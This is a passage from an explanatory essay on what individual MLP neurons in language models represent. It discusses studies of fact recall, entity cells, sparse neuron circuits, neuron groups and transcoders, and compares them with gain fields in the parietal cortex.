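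The last step is to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream, so a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. Gurnee and colleagues also found features, or patterns of activity, that appear only when the next word is too long. An MLP neuron could produce such a feature by subtracting the remaining space from the word's length and applying ReLU. But they did not trace the step to particular MLP neurons, so their study does not directly show an MLP layer combining the two quantities.

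The evidence for the count itself is causal. When the researchers replaced the part of the residual stream that carries the count with the average for a different count, the model changed where it broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found a similar curve in Llama-3.1-8B, and removing the curve's three main directions sharply increased line-breaking errors.

### Activity that later layers cannot detect

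Some changes in a basis-function layer's activity don't affect its existing readouts, but a new readout could respond to them. A transformer is more restrictive, because its MLP neurons influence later layers only through the residual stream, which usually has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons. According to Yao and colleagues, GPT-2 Large has 5,120 neurons in each MLP layer and 1,280 dimensions in its residual stream. The neurons' activities could therefore change in at least 3,840 independent directions without changing what the layer adds to the residual stream.

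A layer with three neurons and a two-dimensional residual stream shows how this happens. Suppose the neurons' output vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

| Activities of the three neurons | What the layer adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | (3, 3) |
| 1, 1, 2 | (3, 3) |

A probe is a decoder that an experimenter trains to read some quantity from a network's activity. A probe on the three neurons can distinguish the two patterns, for example by subtracting the third activity from the first. But every later layer receives the same vector in both cases, so training those layers further could not recover the difference from the MLP layer's output unless the MLP layer's output weights also changed.

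In the network of Nanda and colleagues, 512 neurons write to 128 dimensions, so at least 384 directions of neuron activity have no effect on the output. The output weights depend almost entirely on ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five circles. Keeping only those ten directions halved the network's error measure. Removing only them made the network worse than one that gives every answer equal probability.

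A quantity that a probe decodes only from undetectable activity may still reach later layers by another route, because the residual stream also carries the MLP layer's input forward. Blocking that route did not affect accuracy in Nanda and colleagues' network, but in other models an experimenter would have to test both routes. Training the probe on the MLP layer's output vector, instead of on its neurons, shows whether the information is available through that layer.

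## What experiments on MLP neurons show about their content

An MLP neuron can compute exactly the AND that a gain-modulated neuron only approximates. Suppose one input is 1 if a person's first name is Michael and 0 if not, and another is 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 if not. A neuron that computes

ReLU(*michael* + *jordan* − 1)

has an activity of 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith, Keith Jordan and Keith Smith. On the conjunctive reading, it represents the combination of the two names.

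Language models have to combine names in a similar way to recall facts about people. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to expect a Michael Duncan or a Tim Jordan to play it. A model cannot give high scores to only the real players by adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname, for the same reason that a head-centred readout cannot just add retinal location and eye position.

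### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda looked for the neurons that combine names. They studied Pythia 2.8B, a language model that could recall whether each of 1,500 athletes played baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, they reduced the relevant part of the model to a few steps. Early attention layers add the first name's vector to the surname's. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons in total, then transform the sum so that a linear readout can extract the sport. This reduced network gave the correct sport for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set.

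The team's simplest hypothesis was that each important neuron computes an AND of the two names and writes everything the model knows about that athlete to the residual stream. It made three predictions, and all of them failed:

1. The five layers should work independently. In fact, replacing the signal from one layer to another with its average made the model's predictions worse, especially when the signal came from the first of the five.
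2. The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and knocked out neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.
3. The neurons that directly affect the answer should compute the AND themselves.

To test the third prediction, the team calculated a "non-linear excess" from a neuron's average activity *E* for four kinds of name:

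excess = *E*(both names) − *E*(first name only) − *E*(surname only) + *E*(neither)

The excess is 0 if the neuron adds the effects of the two names, 1 if it computes an ideal AND, and −1 if it computes an OR. For the gain-modulated unit that an earlier section compared with an AND, the same formula gives 92 − 8 − 8 + 1, or 77% of its maximum activity.

In a language model, researchers can also measure the excess in a neuron's summed input, before the neuron applies its nonlinear function. In the median neuron, this function accounted for only about 23% of the excess, and the rest was already in the input. Most of these neurons were therefore responding to a combination that earlier neurons had computed. The team cautioned that the test involved many subjective choices. The result still suggests caution in interpreting parietal recordings, which can show that a neuron's firing depends on a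 combination of signals but not that the neuron itself combined them.

### Scrambling names before looking them up

The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", has two stages. The first layers turn each full name into a pattern almost unrelated to the patterns for other names, even those that share a first name or surname. Later layers then use these patterns to look up facts. The scrambling would help because a neuron that reads the original sum cannot distinguish real players from invented ones such as Michael Duncan.

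The early layers did partly break this additive structure. On a scale from 0%, where a layer's output is still a sum of contributions from the two names, to 100%, where none of that structure remains, most of the MLP layers scored 60% to 70%. However, a probe could predict the sport better with each successive layer, whereas pure scrambling would leave no trace of the sport until the lookup began. The layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, which pure scrambling would not do. The team rejected the strict version of the hypothesis but thought a weaker one might be partly true, though they found it very hard to test.

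One neuron in the fifth layer (counting from zero) did have a recognisable role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activity with its average raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, roughly equivalent to reducing the probability of the right answer from 85% to 75%. It worked partly by strengthening a baseball signal already in the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze later found that neurons that strengthen what they detect predominate in the early and middle layers of 12 other models, and suggested that these neurons help with factual recall.

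In ordinary text, though, the neuron also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that it responded to "goal" because it also suppresses American football, a sport without goalkeepers. On that interpretation, the neuron distinguishes between sports, and "baseball" describes only part of what it does.

### When there is no rule to find

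The team considered that they had mostly failed to explain how the five layers work. In a later post, Google DeepMind argues that the task itself may be the reason. If no general rule connects names with sports, a network can only memorise the answers, and its intermediate neurons have no useful category to detect. A neuron that outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge then has only a list as its description:

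3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

Any neuron in any network has such a list for a finite set of inputs. In pure memorisation, the list is the only description of the neuron. In a network that classifies images, a neuron may also have a shorter description, such as "vertical edge on the left", because edges help the network classify images it has never seen.

This argument gives the no-content reading less support than it seems to. It concerns which descriptions are useful, and someone who thinks the units have content could still accept the list, joined by "or", as that content, even if it is unhelpful. The argument also depends on the task. Changing coordinates follows a rule, *a* = *r* + *e*, so a receptive field and a gain curve can predict a parietal unit's response to untested combinations. Even the athlete task was not pure memorisation, since the surname alone allowed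 guesses that were better than chance. The post compares such tasks with forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a learner has to memorise exceptions such as "children".

### Neurons for particular people and places

Later work found both more distributed and more local mechanisms for recalling facts. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that models use several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) constructs MLPs that store chosen facts, rather than analysing trained MLPs. The researchers know how a constructed MLP stores facts, but a trained one may store them differently.

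The strongest evidence for single neurons comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues' *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026). They looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person, place or thing across different prompts. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the best candidates for 200 well-known entities were in the first six of 28 layers.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses these neurons. In the first, Yona and colleagues multiplied the activity of the candidate neuron for Barack Obama by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind. In the second experiment, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average pattern for all entities and then activated the neuron for the entity that had been named.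 On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. With another entity's neuron, or with none, the figure was 1.8%.

These results favour a single-neuron reading more than those from Pythia, where different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan. But the interventions were strong. Multiplying by −3 makes a neuron subtract three times what it would normally add, which could cancel information from other neurons as well as removing its own. In the second experiment, Yona and colleagues chose the most effective strength for each entity from settings of up to 200 times the neuron's normal difference from the average. The causal evidence was also weaker in most of the other six models.

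Some of these neurons may not stand for entities. One is the top candidate for both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Yona and colleagues measured activity at the last token of each name, so these neurons may respond mainly to the final word. But the candidate for Paris stayed the same across several languages, and the one for Obama survived most misspellings, which a detector for one exact word would not do.

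### A few hundred neurons can control a behaviour

Many researchers had stopped using neurons as units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They turned instead to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a large set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some behaviours can be explained with few neurons, without SAEs.

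Their main test used Llama 3.1 8B and the agreement between subjects and verbs. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Arora and colleagues measured the difference *m* between the model's scores for the two verbs. They then selected a set of neurons, called a circuit, and replaced the activity of all the other MLP neurons with their averages:

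faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with everything averaged) / (*m* for the full model − *m* with everything averaged)

If *m* is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit averaged and everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

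About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured each MLP layer's output, after its weights had mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from the individual numbers in that output needed about 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better than these outputs because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is also why individual units matter in the Zipser-Andersen network. A more accurate way of estimating each unit's influence removed the remaining difference in circuit size between neurons and SAE features.

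They also traced how a version of the same model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activity of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

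This weakens one argument for the intermediate-stage reading, that single neurons are too mixed to be useful units, but it doesn't establish what they represent. The "say a capital" neuron is automatically described as responding to "is" in text about state capitals, while its effect is to favour a capital as the next word. Its content could be the condition that activates it, the answer it promotes or neither. The size of its effect doesn't settle which, because something can have a large effect without representing anything, as a firing pin does. Sparsity in one task also doesn't rule out a neuron doing something quite different in another.

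A small number of neurons doesn't guarantee a simple explanation either. When Arora and colleagues also removed connections between neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

### Groups of neurons as units

A concept may instead correspond to a small group of neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, looked for neurons that tend to be active together. They recorded an MLP layer's activity for many tokens in a matrix *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximated it as

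*A* ≈ *ZY*

Each column of *Z* describes a group by giving each neuron a weight. The method keeps only the largest weights, so each group contains few neurons. *Y* gives each group's contribution to each token, and these contributions cannot be negative.

In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, more than three-quarters of the groups responded more to new sentences about their supposed concept than to neutral ones. Activating a group also steered the model's text towards the concept better than activating an SAE feature did. It often matched or beat a method that uses labelled examples of the concept.

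The days of the week show how the groups fit together. The groups for different days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Shafran and colleagues amplified these sets separately in GPT-2 Large and measured how the scores for each day's name changed:

| Neurons amplified | Change for their own day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
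| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 | (the same neurons serve every day) |

The shared neurons promote all seven days, so they cannot represent Tuesday on their own. The Tuesday neurons work mainly by suppressing the other days. The content "Tuesday" therefore seems to belong to the two groups together, as the intermediate-stage reading suggests. Each group may also have its own content, such as "a day of the week". That content would belong to the group rather than to single neurons, since the experiment did not test the neurons one at a time.

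The groups also depend partly on the method. Shafran and colleagues note that different random starting values can lead to different decompositions, and they tested fewer than 500 groups per layer. If a group steers the model, its pattern of activity has an effect, but another way of dividing the same activity might work equally well.

### Replacing the neurons altogether

A transcoder avoids the question of which neurons belong together. It is a new, wider layer that researchers train to produce the same output as an MLP layer from the same input, with only a few units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to minimise

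‖MLP(**x**) − TC(**x**)‖² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ

where TC(**x**) is the transcoder's output, the *z*ᵢ are the activities of its units and *λ* sets the penalty for activity. The original neurons appear nowhere in this formula except through their combined output.

The replacement makes circuits easier to trace. An SAE feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a later feature varies with the input. A transcoder unit's direct effect on a later unit is its activity multiplied by a fixed number, which researchers can calculate from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues could tell from the weights alone that one unit in GPT-2 Small responds to the endings of Polish and similar surnames. In a blind comparison in another model, they found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder units and 38 of 50 SAE features.

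This success shows that the layer's overall computation can have a readable description even if its neurons do not, but not that any neuron or group of neurons has the content of a transcoder unit. Similarly, a look-up table could replace a basis-function layer and give the same outputs, although its units would be tuned very differently.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example in which a transcoder invents a conjunction. The original layer takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

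|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Olah made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training examples. The original layer has no unit for that exact list, but the transcoder developed one because activating one unit instead of three reduced the penalty.

Small changes to the input can reveal differences between the transcoder and the original layer even when their outputs match. In the original layer, changing the first number affects only the first output, but the transcoder's extra unit affects all three. When Olah also trained the transcoder to match the original layer's response to small changes, the extra unit disappeared.

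The problem can be worse when one replacement spans several layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP neurons in an 18-layer model with a "cross-layer" transcoder, whose units can contribute to every later MLP output. The replacement chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may use different mechanisms from the original, though its predictions about the effects of interventions were mostly right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small model with a known mechanism, where such a transcoder turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations. If this happened with the question about Dallas, the replacement could go straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" and skip a "Texas" stage that the original model used.

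### What carries over from the parietal cortex

The mathematical arguments about parietal units apply equally to MLP neurons, but other parts of the comparison are less secure.

Scientists have to infer what a gain field in the parietal cortex is for, but they know that a transformer is trained to predict the next token. That task fits Shea's idea of an outcome that learning has stabilised. But training does not assign a task to each neuron, and it leaves open what the neurons' contents would be about. A neuron that helps a model predict "basketball" after Michael Jordan's name might represent a fact about the man or a regularity in what people write. The monkey's case is clearer, because its success depends on whether its hand reaches the light.

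The relevant variables are also harder to identify for MLP neurons. Andersen and Mountcastle knew to vary the direction of gaze, and a parietal neuron's response at one angle helps predict its response at the next. Names have no such order, so an experimenter who tested an MLP neuron only on athletes would call it a baseball neuron and miss its response to "External Links".

One test proposed earlier for parietal neurons was whether behaviour depends only on a weighted sum of their activity. A transformer's architecture guarantees a version of this result for MLP neurons, so finding it would not support the intermediate-stage reading of them.

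By analogy with the parietal debate, the intermediate-stage reading would gain support if a group of neurons detected and steered a concept much better than its best single member. None of these studies was designed to test this. Shafran and colleagues compared their groups with SAE features, not with single neurons. In the experiment by Yona and colleagues, activating five neurons instead of one increased the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79, which favours the single neuron.

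The best evidence for the conjunctive reading would be a neuron that computes the combination itself, responds to little else in ordinary text and, when altered, affects only what depends on that combination. The entity cells partly meet the last condition, but Yona and colleagues did not test the first. The product in a gated neuron is not enough evidence, because of the double checking described earlier.

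The view that a neuron has no content would be most plausible for one that affects the model's answers but whose activity has no description that helps explain why those answers are right. Some of the neurons that look up athletes' sports may be like this. But researchers may have missed the right description, and on Ramsey's view, even a neuron with a perfect description could be only a relay.
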